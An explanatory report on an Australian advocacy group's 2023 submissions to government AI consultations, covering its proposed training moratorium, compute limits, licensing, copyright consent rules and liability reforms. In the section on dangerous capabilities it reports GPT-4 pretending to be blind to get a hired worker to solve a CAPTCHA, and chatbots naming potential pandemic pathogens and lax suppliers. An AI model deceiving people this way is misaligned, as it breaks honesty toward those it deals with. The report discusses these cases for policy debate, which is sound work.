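# The Campaign for AI Safety's submissions to Australian government consultations on AI

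## The campaign and the 2023 federal consultation

The Campaign for AI Safety is a small Australian association that the market researcher Nik Samoylov founded in 2023. Its main demand was a legal moratorium on training the most capable AI systems until stated conditions were met. It also wanted licences for the companies that build such systems and a public body responsible for AI safety. In 2023 it put these demands to the Australian government, which was consulting the public on how to regulate AI, and wrote to two state parliamentary inquiries. The government first responded to its consultation in January 2024. It is hard to tell whether the campaign, run by a handful of volunteers, influenced that response or later policies.

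### A market researcher's campaign

Samoylov launched the campaign with a post on the online forum LessWrong, *Campaign for AI Safety* (2023). He wrote that he generally agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development. Samoylov wanted a radical slowdown in AI capabilities, vastly more money for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and laws and treaties to buy time. A question about Yudkowsky's argument had recently drawn laughter at a White House press conference, and Samoylov took this as a sign of how far public debate had to move. He admitted to commenters that until a couple of weeks earlier he had thought artificial general intelligence was nonsense.

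Samoylov could offer his experience in market research. He had founded the research firm Conjointly, and in *AI alignment research grant* (Samoylov, 2023) he had just announced AUD 20,000 for alignment research that used market research techniques. The campaign was "just me and my wife", and he asked for help from people who knew advertising, law, politics or accounting.

The replies were wary. One commenter warned of the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful action to go ahead because the most optimistic member of a group acts alone. Another preferred to leave critical decisions to researchers rather than politicians, because politicians would probably care more about appearance than substance. Samoylov promised to consult more widely, but he still believed that nobody would solve alignment soon, that the best course was to stop developing new capabilities indefinitely, and that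 only the force of law could do that. His view partly explains why a publicity campaign began writing to governments.

Volunteers shared the drafting. Samoylov and a few of them prepared a list of demands for Australian and American policymakers, called "Strong and appropriate regulation of advanced AI to protect humanity". In an early June 2023 update, the Campaign for AI Safety thanked Miles Tidmarsh and Sue Anne Wong for working on a response to Britain's competition regulator, and listed the new Australian paper among three consultations to answer next.

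The campaign was always short of money. At one point in 2023, Samoylov reported in *An update on the campaign for AI safety dot org* that its account held $2,073.24, less than it spent in a week. By 30 June it had AUD 37.33 left, according to an August update from the Campaign for AI Safety. These single-day balances do not show its full budget. Donors and paying members had funded billboards in San Francisco and a test radio advertisement in Cairns, and the campaign later commissioned a national opinion poll. It still had far fewer resources than the technology companies that responded to the same consultation.

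### How the consultation worked

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, then under minister Ed Husic, opened the consultation on 1 June 2023 with a paper titled "Safe and responsible AI in Australia". The paper listed questions, and anyone could reply online. The lawyers Mellis and Thomas (2023) explained in *An AI balancing act* that the department would also take comments on other matters arising from the paper. This mattered to the campaign because its main demand was not among the listed questions. The department extended the deadline from 26 July to 4 August, and the campaign had made its submission by the time of its August update.

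Afterwards the department published every submission that was not confidential. It did not have to answer each one individually, and the government replied to them collectively in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), which grouped their points by theme. Samoylov also had a parliamentary petition, which came before the House of Representatives on 31 July 2023. Husic, as the responsible minister, then had 90 days to respond to the petition, but there was no such deadline for the submission. Anyone who wants to know what became of the submission has to compare its demands with later government policy, and a match can have many causes.

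### The discussion paper

The department asked 20 questions, which the law firm Cornwalls reprinted in full in *Mind the Gap* (2023). The early ones deal with definitions and with gaps in existing law. Later ones take up transparency, bans and public trust, and the last seven concern a "risk-based approach", in which the legal duties on an AI system grow with the harm it could do. The department had drafted a version with three tiers, close to the European Union's proposed AI Act. Another law firm set them out in Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023):

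| Tier | Impact | Examples | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor; limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, shopping recommendations | Basic self-assessment, user training, internal monitoring |
| Medium | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | Credit checks for loans, generative AI in schools and workplaces | Fuller self-assessment, human involvement at set points, recurring training, frequent monitoring |
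| High | Very high; systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, self-driving cars | The most onerous duties, including external audits |

Nearly everything in the examples column is a use of AI. Sorting by use is a sensible way to separate spam filters from surgical robots, but it fits badly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Such a model has no single use when a company trains it. The same system might later recommend shoes or help assess a loan, and would fall into a different tier each time. The campaign worried about what the model itself might be able to do, whatever product was built on it.

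The department had seen part of this difficulty. In Question 19, it asked how a risk-based approach might apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In Question 10, it asked whether to ban any high-risk "applications or technologies" completely. This came closest to inviting proposals for a moratorium, although the examples in Question 12 (social scoring, some facial recognition) were again uses of AI. None of the 20 questions mentions extinction or catastrophe.

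The harms the department did name were deepfakes and misinformation, chatbots that encourage self-harm, and discrimination by biased algorithms. A companion report on generative AI from the National Science and Technology Council added a general warning, quoted in iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation*, that some categories of emerging risk "are difficult to forecast".

Other respondents also noticed the gap. The Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit that researches responsible AI, complained that the proposed approach neither acknowledged nor addressed the new dangers to public safety from frontier models. It thought the tiers would also handle ordinary risks badly, because those depend on context. Among other measures, it recommended a government body with the technical expertise to write, and perhaps enforce, rules for frontier development. In *Safe and Responsible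 AI*, the advocacy group Good Ancestors Project feared that the government might be disregarding catastrophic risk in pursuit of economic benefit.

That fear had some basis. The consultation was meant to get Australians to use AI more as well as to control its risks, so the campaign was trying to raise public concern about AI while the department hoped to reduce it. Mellis and Thomas trace the reasoning that low public trust in AI held back adoption and that better rules might raise both. In Question 11, the department asked what could increase trust "to encourage more people to use AI". Husic, in *Safe and responsible AI*, the statement that launched the paper, called the task a balancing act with a "massive" upside and pointed to $41 million in the latest budget for responsible AI.

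### Who answered

The Australian Government counted over 500 submissions, more than 20% of them from individuals. Another 345 people attended virtual town halls and over 200 attended roundtables. By November 2023 the department had published 448 of the submissions, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The firm's sample of these included submissions from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, National Australia Bank and the national science agency, CSIRO. Most of the sample supported some kind of risk-based approach. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and one of the companies the campaign wanted to restrain, joined the campaign in supporting a form of licensing. It recommended registration and licensing requirements for future generations of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built.

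The share of submissions from individuals is a poor guide to what Australians in general thought, because people who write to a department about AI already care about it. Some also had help from the Good Ancestors Project, which ran workshops across Australia and online where volunteers could learn how the process worked and draft their own submissions. There is nothing improper in that, but a random sample is a much better guide to public opinion.

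### The Roy Morgan poll

The campaign paid the polling company Roy Morgan to survey 1,481 Australians aged 16 and over by text message from 9 to 11 August 2023. Roy Morgan asked half of them whether they agreed or disagreed that "Overall, artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems than it solves". It asked the other half whether they agreed or disagreed that AI solves more problems than it creates. People are somewhat inclined to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, and splitting the sample this way lets the resulting errors roughly cancel.

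Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023) reported that, after weighting, 57% of respondents believed AI creates more problems than solutions, and 43% believed the opposite. Women (62%) were more sceptical than men (52%), and people over 50 were more sceptical than those under 35. One in five respondents agreed that AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades".

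With a sample this size, the margin of error on the first result is about two and a half percentage points either way, which is too small to account for the majority. The extinction figure is harder to interpret, because someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two could both honestly answer yes. The 20% see a risk, but the result doesn't show how many of them expect extinction to happen. The published results also don't include a "don't know" answer, which many people might have chosen on a subject like this.

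In Roy Morgan's release, Samoylov said the poll suggested that people wanted regulation, and that the government had no time to delay "banning the development of dangerous AI". The poll gives some support to the claim about regulation. Among those who thought AI created more problems, the need for regulation was the second most common reason they gave in their own words, after job losses. But the poll gives no support for a ban, because Roy Morgan did not ask about a ban, a licence or a moratorium. Fieldwork began five days after the federal consultation closed, too late for the results to go into the campaign's submission.

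Later polls support the finding. When Roy Morgan put the same questions to 3,543 adults in October 2025, 65% said that AI created more problems than it solved and 25% saw a risk of extinction (*Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves*, 2025). The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, asked a differently worded question in 2026 and found that 64% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, up 12 points in two years (*Artificial intelligence majority say risks outweigh benefits*). Public opinion moved toward the campaign's position, though after 2023 there were many reasons for that besides the campaign.

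### Weiss-Blatt's criticism

Samoylov also used surveys to find out which wording persuaded people, and this drew the campaign's sharpest critic. In October 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, published a two-part attack called "The AI Panic Campaign". The newsletter Ben's Bites summarised her case in *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*. She argued that groups such as the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory test which narratives best persuade people that AI will cause human extinction, then tailor them by age, gender and politics. In one of her examples, "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. She said the groups exaggerate the threat in the media and then send governments proposals for severe restrictions, such as a ban on training above a certain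 amount of computing power.

The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) replied briefly in its update at the end of that month. It accused her of "cherry-picking screenshots" from its website to fit "a contrived narrative", and added that more people now knew about its work thanks to her.

The two sides largely agree on the facts. Samoylov had said openly that he was testing narratives that could convince people of the need for a moratorium, and that he meant to turn the results into a handbook. His June update reported how much people agreed with each phrase and how much concern it caused. "Killer AI" and "uncontrollable AI" caused more concern than "godlike AI" but won less agreement, so the campaign kept "godlike AI" as a decent working term, especially for younger audiences. This kind of testing is common in advertising, and the campaign published its results. But Weiss-Blatt had a point about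 the criterion, because the tests measure whether a phrase persuades people, and an inaccurate phrase can do that. Neither the campaign's surveys nor her articles could show whether the danger is real.

Her broader argument fits this campaign less well. In a December 2023 article for the blog Techdirt, *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she described a "well-oiled" machine funded with half a billion dollars by organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. She did not name the Campaign for AI Safety in the article, and the association ended its financial year with AUD 37.33. In late October 2023 it was still asking supporters for donations, this time towards a small run of billboards in London before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. It is unclear whether the association is still active.

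## The moratorium, the licences and the safety body that the campaign proposed

In its federal submission of August 2023, the campaign asked for changes to existing laws where AI had exposed gaps, and for new laws and public bodies to deal with dangers that existing laws could not handle. Its case for halting advanced AI was part of the second request. The campaign summarised the federal submission that October in its *Submission* (2023) to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry, and followed the summary with a longer and more exact list of demands for the state. Nearly all the detail about thresholds and enforcement comes from the state list, and the federal wording may have differed.

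| Demand | Federal submission, August 2023, as the campaign summarised it | State submission, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on development | Prohibit highly advanced AI that is uninterpretable, agentic and shows signs of dangerous capabilities | Prohibit general-purpose AI more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Limits on use | Prohibit the same systems throughout Australia; keep general-purpose, uninterpretable and autonomous AI out of critical infrastructure indefinitely | Keep overly powerful, dangerous or autonomous AI out of government and critical infrastructure, with a limit on training compute |
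| Licences | None in the summary | Once other countries license developers, let only those developers supply high-risk systems |
| Safety body | New bodies for AI, without detail | A ministerial power to ban technologies; support for a Californian bill that included a review body |

"Uninterpretable" means that nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions, and "agentic" means that it acts without a human approving each step. The campaign also listed its general demands in "Strong and appropriate regulation of advanced AI to protect humanity", but its drafters did not expect that version to be final. In September, the campaign still planned to update its main policy document.

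To see what the rules would have done, suppose a company in California trains a model more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and sells access to it over the internet. Its customers in Sydney are a law firm, a public hospital and an electricity company.

### A ban on development beyond GPT-4

The campaign took its GPT-4 threshold from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, issued in March 2023. Its more than 1,000 signatories included Australian academics, as InnovationAus reported in *Aussie academics join push to pause AI training beyond GPT-4*. The signatories wanted a pause of at least six months, and wrote that powerful systems should not be developed until people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. The campaign set no end date for its proposed ban, and in October it did not specify a test for lifting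 it.

To enforce the ban, the Campaign for AI Safety wanted the government to monitor the use of computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, which uses a lot of electricity, so the government would monitor power use in data centres. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and report large computing jobs. Offenders would face fines set as a percentage of worldwide turnover, and companies, their directors and their employees would also face criminal penalties.

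Such monitoring can reveal that someone is running a very large job, but not how capable the resulting model will be, and the ban was about capability. OpenAI had not published the compute it used for GPT-4, so inspectors would have had no official figure to compare a new run with. The state would have had to choose its own compute threshold, and the campaign did not suggest one for this ban.

The campaign's argument for stopping development starts from the premise that AI developers do not understand how their models work inside and have not reliably shown that they can control them. This was widely accepted in 2023. The campaign could cite Microsoft researchers who had studied GPT-4 and called explaining its mechanisms "a formidable challenge".

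The next premise is that capabilities keep growing and some of the new ones are dangerous. The campaign cited a test in which GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a hired worker would solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites) for it. In an MIT exercise it also described, chatbots took less than an hour to give students without scientific training instructions for engineering four potential pandemic pathogens, and named suppliers unlikely to check their orders. These results are worrying, but the students did not try to make anything, so the exercise could not show whether they would have succeeded. In a third case, from 2022, researchers adjusted a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and it generated molecules that could be deadlier than existing chemical weapons. The proposed ban fits this case poorly because the system was a specialised model far smaller than GPT-4,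 so no limit on frontier training would have applied to it.

The campaign argued that the time to act is before anyone builds a very powerful system, because once it exists people can copy it and misuse is hard to prevent. This argument is persuasive for a model whose files are published or stolen, but weaker for one that stays on a company's servers, because the company can still restrict it or switch it off.

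The last premise is that little would be lost by stopping. The campaign considered the current level of AI "optimal", with manageable risks and many years of benefits still to come. But much of its evidence of danger came from existing models, including GPT-4. If those models could help an amateur build a biological weapon, their risks were not obviously manageable, and banning the next model would not remove them.

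### The lower limit for government

For its own agencies, New South Wales would have applied a stricter rule, and here the campaign did give a number. Government would not use any model trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The campaign took this to be roughly the compute behind the original GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The usual way to estimate training compute is to multiply six operations by the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and by the number of tokens, the word fragments in its training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

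6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³

That is three times the proposed limit, so the rule would have excluded the model that the campaign chose as its benchmark. The Campaign for AI Safety also argued that the limit would not disrupt business, because most technologies fell below it, including OpenAI's most-used services. But by October 2023 ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were almost certainly above the limit. In an appendix to the same submission, the campaign proposed rules for how public servants could safely use ChatGPT and Google's Bard, although they could not have used ChatGPT under its proposed limit.

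The campaign did foresee another difficulty with counting operations, which was that better algorithms and data might produce powerful AI from less compute. So it wanted the responsible minister to be able to ban particular technologies as their dangers became known. It was also willing to revise the threshold as new safety research appeared.

In the example, the ban on development does not affect the Californian company, because its data centres are not in New South Wales. The limits on use would prevent the hospital and the electricity company from buying the model, since the hospital is a government service and the grid is critical infrastructure, but the law firm could still buy it.

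The federal proposal to prohibit use throughout Australia might also have stopped the law firm, depending on how one reads the description "uninterpretable, agentic" and showing signs of dangerous capabilities. If a system must have all three properties, the ban would not cover a chatbot that only answers questions. If one is enough, the ban would cover almost everything built with deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, because people cannot fully explain how such systems work. For critical infrastructure, the campaign clearly meant that one was enough. Yet in October it also praised software that spots cracks in bridges and tunnels, and such software commonly uses deep learning.

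### Licences issued by other countries

The Campaign for AI Safety proposed that New South Wales rely on another country's licensing of AI developers. Once a country such as the United States or Britain began issuing licences, the state would let only the developers licensed there supply high-risk systems to its residents. The campaign thought this "practical and fast", because the state would not need to write and run a similar scheme itself. The campaign's model was a framework from the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, in which an independent body would issue the licences and developers would be liable for harms.

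The proposal had no numerical threshold or end date. The state would keep unlicensed suppliers out of the market, but the campaign did not say which agency would enforce this or what the penalty would be.

The campaign did not think that licences were enough. In September, it had welcomed the senators' framework as part of a "profound shift in AI policy", but added that none of the current proposals would prevent or delay superintelligent AI. A licence can require tests and safety plans, but a company that meets the conditions may go on to build something more powerful, so the campaign also wanted a moratorium. However, an American licence could permit the kind of development that the campaign wanted New South Wales to prohibit.

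The effect on the Californian company depends on whether the United States licenses developers. If it does and the company qualifies, the company can sell to the law firm on conditions that American officials have set. If the company fails to qualify, it loses its customers in Sydney, a real but small penalty for a firm with a world market. If the United States never issues licences, the restriction cannot work. It is also unclear how the state would deal with a model that anyone can download free of charge, because there is no supplier to turn away.

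### A safety body with few details

The safety body is the least developed of the three proposals. The campaign asked the Australian government for new bodies, but the October summary does not specify whether these would be AI safety institutes or regulators. An institute tests and studies advanced systems and advises the government, usually without the power to penalise anyone, while a regulator can enforce rules.

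For New South Wales, the Campaign for AI Safety proposed roles for several institutions. The minister would ban dangerous technologies. Government agencies would report each year on the AI they used, so that the state's Information and Privacy Commission could check on them. National standards institutes would work on ways to measure how capable and how safe a system is. The campaign also supported parts of a Californian bill that Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in September 2023. It was an "intent bill", a statement of aims that could not itself become law. Under the bill, developers would disclose their safety plans and the risks they tested for, and a review body would examine the disclosures and carry out audits.

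The campaign argued that companies racing to build more capable systems have little commercial reason to put safety first, and that buyers cannot easily check what they are told. It warned public servants about "safety washing" and wanted sellers to hand over substantial evidence, including the results of independent evaluations. The government would need someone who can understand that evidence, which is a good argument for an expert body whether or not one accepts the moratorium.

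CHOICE, the Australian consumer organisation, described such a body more fully. It supported a well-funded AI Commissioner with a full range of regulatory powers to enforce specialist AI laws, and a digital ombudsman to settle complaints from people harmed online.

A body of either kind could have some leverage over the Californian company, because the company wants to sell. The campaign pointed out that Google, Meta and Microsoft all had offices and large businesses in New South Wales, and that the state already made traders disclose certain terms before a sale. The state could likewise make AI developers hand over test results and a description of their training data. Checking those documents is harder. DP-REG, a forum of Australian regulators that includes the competition and privacy authorities, noted that its members already had trouble using their investigative powers to reach algorithms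 and code stored overseas. The body could advise the hospital not to buy, but it would need the company's consent or help from American authorities to inspect a data centre in California.

### Objections and replies

The example illustrates the most obvious objection, that an Australian moratorium would have stopped very little development. The Campaign for AI Safety admitted that the vast majority of sophisticated development took place outside Australia, because the country lacked computing power and skilled workers, and concluded that a ban would have minimal impact in New South Wales. The lack of local development would indeed have limited the ban's disadvantages, but it would have limited the benefits equally. The campaign's stated reason for proposing the ban anyway was that it would respond to public warnings from researchers and leading developers.

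The Campaign for AI Safety's better reply was that it also wanted a worldwide halt. It ran a competition for students to draft a moratorium treaty, and in August 2023 it announced the winners and published the entries with copyright waived so that anyone could use them. It was also preparing a submission to a United Nations review of AI governance. One commenter on *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously*, a 2023 forum post about a related open letter, made a similar case for lobbying the Australian government. The commenter expected Australia, left to itself, to be sceptical in any talks on a global agreement, and thought this would do real harm given the country's geopolitical position.

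A domestic ban could also help a treaty, because Australia would already have the monitoring that a treaty would require, and companies could not move their training there to escape bans elsewhere. But these benefits depend on the United States and China agreeing to stop, and the campaign offered no evidence that an Australian example would persuade them.

A second objection is that the proposals were too hasty. In its *KWM Submission*, the commercial law firm King & Wood Mallesons urged the federal government not to rush into regulation in response to the "hype and panic" of the previous few months. It wanted the government to see what existing laws could do first, and to aim any new rules at identifiable and serious risks. The firm was not writing about the campaign in particular, but its advice is close to the opposite of a ban on systems that nobody had yet built.

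The campaign answered that the companies themselves were among those raising the alarm. It cited the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others who shared its fears appealed to ordinary caution. Jenna Ong, a community organiser in Canberra, said in Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI* that she did not know for sure whether AI was an existential risk, but that common-sense precautions were worth taking "just in case".

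The main disagreement is about when to act on a danger that people cannot yet observe. Waiting for evidence is sensible when a government can correct its mistakes afterwards, as it can with most of the harms in the discussion paper, but it is a poor rule when a mistake cannot be undone. Precautions have downsides too, and uncertainty that justifies testing and disclosure does not automatically justify a ban with no end date.

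King & Wood Mallesons also opposed burdens unique to Australia, which could cut local businesses off from AI available overseas. *A Response to Proposals for AI Legislation in Australia*, which describes existential risk as a mainstream concern, also insists that regulation should not seriously prevent the use of existing AI. It gives the example of Anthropic, which had not offered its chatbot Claude in a market with stricter rules. The campaign's licensing proposal holds up well against this objection, since a developer with an American licence would not face a second set of tests in Australia. Its limits on use are more vulnerable, because no other government had adopted the 10²³ limit and the campaign was wrong about how many popular products it would exclude.

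Licences can also protect the companies that already have them. The campaign devoted part of its October submission to its concerns about the market power of Google, Microsoft and Meta, but it did not address how those concerns conflict with a rule that admits only developers with a foreign licence. Such a rule favours companies that can afford to obtain a licence.

### What others asked for

Other groups concerned about catastrophic risk mostly asked for less. Good Ancestors Policy, which had run the workshops for people writing submissions, wanted the government to acknowledge the risk, join international agreements and fund safety research. It also proposed an Australian AI laboratory to assess models and build safe ones. Its summary of its submission does not include a moratorium.

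The group also helped organise the Australians for AI Safety letter, which Mulheron (2023) covered for the radio programme The Wire on 21 July. The signatories asked Husic to recognise catastrophic and existential risks, address them alongside the known ones, work with other countries on governance, and support safety research (*Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously*, 2023). Yanni Kyriacos, who signed the letter, later told politicians that the group had also called for an AI Commission or a similar body. Greg Sadler, the spokesman, complained that Husic had dismissed such dangers as "darkly negative", and said the signatories wanted a "measured approach" that included AI safety. This was probably an easier request than a ban to make of a minister who would not discuss the danger.

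The Australia Institute, a think tank in Canberra, asked for a different kind of moratorium. In *Submission*, Guiao recommended that the government first draw up a register of AI risks and then suspend the most harmful applications. Under such a rule, the Californian company could keep training and selling its model, but its customers would have to avoid the suspended uses. Like the discussion paper, this proposal sorts AI by use, and it has the same weakness with general-purpose models.

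The Gradient Institute's proposal was nearer to the campaign's. McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, separated the risks of an application, such as unfair decisions about loans, from risks that arise while a company is developing a model. They argued that existing regulators could handle application risks with better guidance. But dangerous abilities can emerge unpredictably as developers use more compute, and testers may miss them before release because a harmful ability might stay hidden until a user happens to enter a prompt that triggers it. They concluded that the government had to regulate development itself, as it already does with medicines and genetically modified organisms.

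The campaign rejected a ban on all frontier models, on the grounds that not every such model is dangerous. Developers would instead have to show that releasing a model would not endanger public safety. The campaign proposed global safety standards, national licensing and liability laws to help enforce them, and an expert body to advise the Australian government. It argued that a purely national approach would fail because a pandemic or a cyberattack would not stop at the border, and suggested that Australia sponsor a resolution at the UN General Assembly. It cited as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted chemicals damaging the ozone layer.

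Applied strictly, this standard might have stopped as much as the campaign's ban. McCalman and colleagues argued that nobody could guarantee that a sufficiently capable model had no hidden and highly destructive ability. If so, no developer could show that such a model posed no danger, and the Californian company would have to keep its model off the Australian market until testing improved. But the company could still train the model and would know what it had to prove before selling it.

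## The submissions on copyright and legal redress, and to the state inquiries

The Campaign for AI Safety also wanted rules that would make AI development slower and more expensive without prohibiting it. It asked for stronger copyright and, with a law firm's help, argued that it should be easier to sue AI companies. It raised copyright first, in *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023). The state parliament received this submission on 2 July 2023, within a week of the first press reports that it would hold an inquiry into AI, and numbered it Submission 1.

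### Consent for training data

Generative AI models are trained on large amounts of text, images and video. Much of this material is under copyright, and developers had mostly copied it without asking. The campaign argued that writers and artists had never imagined this use when they published their work, and that copyright law was not written with it in mind. The campaign wanted Australian parliaments to settle the matter by legislation instead of waiting for the courts.

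Under the campaign's proposals, a developer would need specific consent from the owner of each work used in training. A ticked box on a registration form would not be enough, and a video or gaming platform could not make consent a condition of using its service. The campaign preferred a separate contract, with payment and time to negotiate. Owners could permit training but refuse to let a company offer imitations "in the style of" the author, and they could join a collective bargaining scheme. Developers would have to publish references to all the works they had used. Training on another model's output would count as training on the works used to train that model, so developers could not avoid the rules that way.

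The Campaign for AI Safety's first example was ChatGPT, which could reproduce parts of copyrighted books, with some errors, and summarise them. This might reduce demand for the originals. Authors could not easily find out whether OpenAI had used their work, because its paper on GPT-3 identified some of the data only by names such as "Books1". The second example was Gemini, a model that Google was still building. The press had reported that Google might train it on YouTube videos, and the campaign wanted the law to make this clearly illegal unless the uploaders had agreed.

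Some of these proposals would have extended the law considerably, although the campaign described them all as clarifying it. Copyright protects particular words and images but not a style, so control over imitations would be a new right. The campaign also wanted people who generate content with a model to be liable for infringement along with the company that trained it. A café owner who asked a chatbot for a slogan could then be liable for copying they had no realistic way to detect.

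The Campaign also proposed that "fair use" should not cover AI training. Fair use is a broad American copyright exception that lets courts decide whether an unlicensed use is reasonable. Australia has only narrower "fair dealing" exceptions for listed purposes such as study, criticism and news reporting. The proposal would therefore have changed little at the time, but it would have stopped developers from relying on fair use if Australia later adopted it.

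### How copyright was supposed to slow AI

The campaign told the committee that, as an AI safety group, it cared about copyright because it expected developers to need "some time and regrouping" to comply, which could help cool down the race between AI companies. It also hoped that enforcement would leave those companies with less power and money. In its own poll, 66% of American adults agreed that artists should be paid when developers train AI on their work. The campaign thought that the companies' failure to pay artists on any scale was a reason to doubt their promises to benefit humanity.

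Copyright probably would not slow the race much. A company that has negotiated and paid can carry on training. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by American authors over pirated books, and it went on to build more capable models. Copyright payments may even concentrate power further because, like developer licences, they favour the companies that can best afford them. Australian copyright law also applies mainly to copying done in Australia, and companies were training the leading models elsewhere.

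The campaign had a better argument for publishing the sources of training data. Researchers disagreed about whether abilities emerge unpredictably as models grow. If a model suggests a dangerous chemical, it may have worked out the answer or may be repeating something it was trained on, and researchers cannot tell which without knowing the training data. In support, the campaign cited a paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues for the idea that the size of the training data might explain the abilities, but Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the sudden jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. The case for disclosure does not depend on that paper. A list of titles would help researchers begin to check where a model's answer came from, though they would often need the texts as well.

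### Google's case and the federal position

In the federal consultation, Google asked for rules that would allow fair use of copyrighted material to train models in Australia, along with a workable way for owners to opt out. It had warned in an earlier copyright review that AI investment would continue to go overseas without more flexible exceptions. The Campaign for AI Safety responded to Google's request with a second submission on copyright, which it described in its August newsletter as "counterbalancing". The campaign also wrote in the newsletter that Google had argued "against copyright" in relation to training, which overstated Google's position.

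Google and the campaign both accepted that owners should be able to refuse the use of their work. Google's approach allowed developers to use a work unless its owner refused, while the campaign's required them to get the owner's permission first.

Google's opt-out default has a practical advantage. A large training set contains work by millions of people, many of them untraceable, and a developer that had to negotiate with each one would probably have to leave most of the material out. Google rejected an opt-in rule for that reason, whereas the campaign would have welcomed the delay. But an opt-out does little for an author who learns about the training afterwards, because developers cannot easily remove one book's influence from a finished model. It also requires people to object when they may not know that anyone has copied their work. The campaign's default is fairer to those authors,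 although a collective licence would be more practical than millions of separate contracts.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the federal government's economic advisory body, asked for views on a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections of works. Writers, musicians and news publishers objected strongly. That October the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled the exception out and asked an existing group of copyright and technology representatives to consider a paid collective licensing scheme, among other options. It is unclear whether this policy had changed by late 2026, or how far the work on licensing had got.

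Rowland's decision was closer to the campaign's position than to Google's, but it did not create the detailed consent rules the campaign had proposed. It also left companies free to train models abroad and sell them in Australia. Rowland presented the decision as protection for Australian creators and did not give slowing AI as a reason.

### Shine Lawyers on compensation for harm

Shine Lawyers, an Australian firm known for class actions, wrote a supplementary submission to the federal consultation in support of the Campaign for AI Safety. Atanaan Ilango and Benjamin Koh of the firm's class actions practice completed it on 25 July 2023. The campaign summarised their proposals in October for the New South Wales inquiry.

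Several companies may stand between an injured person and whoever caused the injury. In the campaign's example, an employer uses recruitment software that is biased against minorities. The employer bought it from a software firm, and it runs on a model trained by OpenAI or Anthropic and supplied by Amazon or Microsoft. The rejected applicant has no contract with most of these companies and cannot see how the model reached its decision. The campaign wanted the applicant to be able to sue any of the companies.

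To win a negligence case, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Shine proposed that courts presume an AI developer owes this duty to users, and to outsiders such as the job applicant, unless the developer persuades the court otherwise. The presumption would apply only to significant harm.

This would help claimants with one part of the case, but perhaps not the hardest part. If nobody can explain why a model rejected an applicant, the applicant will still struggle to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness led to the rejection. The European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive, which the campaign cited as a model, dealt with this more directly by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission abandoned that draft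 in 2025, but the EU has revised the campaign's other European model, the Product Liability Directive, to cover software explicitly. The new rules are due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Shine also wanted compensation for purely financial loss and for "pure mental harm", giving embarrassment and stress as examples. Australian courts award damages for purely financial loss only in limited circumstances, and in New South Wales a negligence claim for pure mental harm requires a recognised psychiatric illness. The proposal would therefore have given people more protection against negligence involving AI than against other negligence, such as careless driving. There is a case for this, since software seldom causes physical injury and much of the harm it does is financial or emotional. But a developer with millions of users could face a huge number of claims for stress,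 and the limit to significant harm would have to exclude most of them.

Finally, Shine wanted the law to cancel any term in an AI company's user agreement that excluded its liability or stopped users from joining a class action. Australian courts could already strike out unfair terms in standard contracts, but a user had to go to court to find out whether a particular term was unfair. In December 2023 the High Court struck out a class action waiver in a cruise company's contract. Shine ran that case for passengers of the *Ruby Princess*, a ship that had a serious COVID-19 outbreak. The ruling makes such waivers harder for AI companies to defend, even without the new law. Rules like these benefit class action firms, as well as users whose individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit.

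The campaign favoured legal redress mainly because it thought the risk of being sued would give developers a reason to put safety first. This probably works for ordinary harms like the biased recruitment software. It works less well for the catastrophes that worried the campaign most, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no one alive to sue.

### What a state could do

The Campaign for AI Safety accepted that the Australian government was responsible for most of the laws affecting AI and was probably best placed to regulate it. It proposed that New South Wales adopt measures for the "residual risk" that federal law would leave. The Constitution gives the federal parliament power over copyright, and a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. In July, the campaign could therefore only ask the state's politicians to work with other parliaments on copyright.

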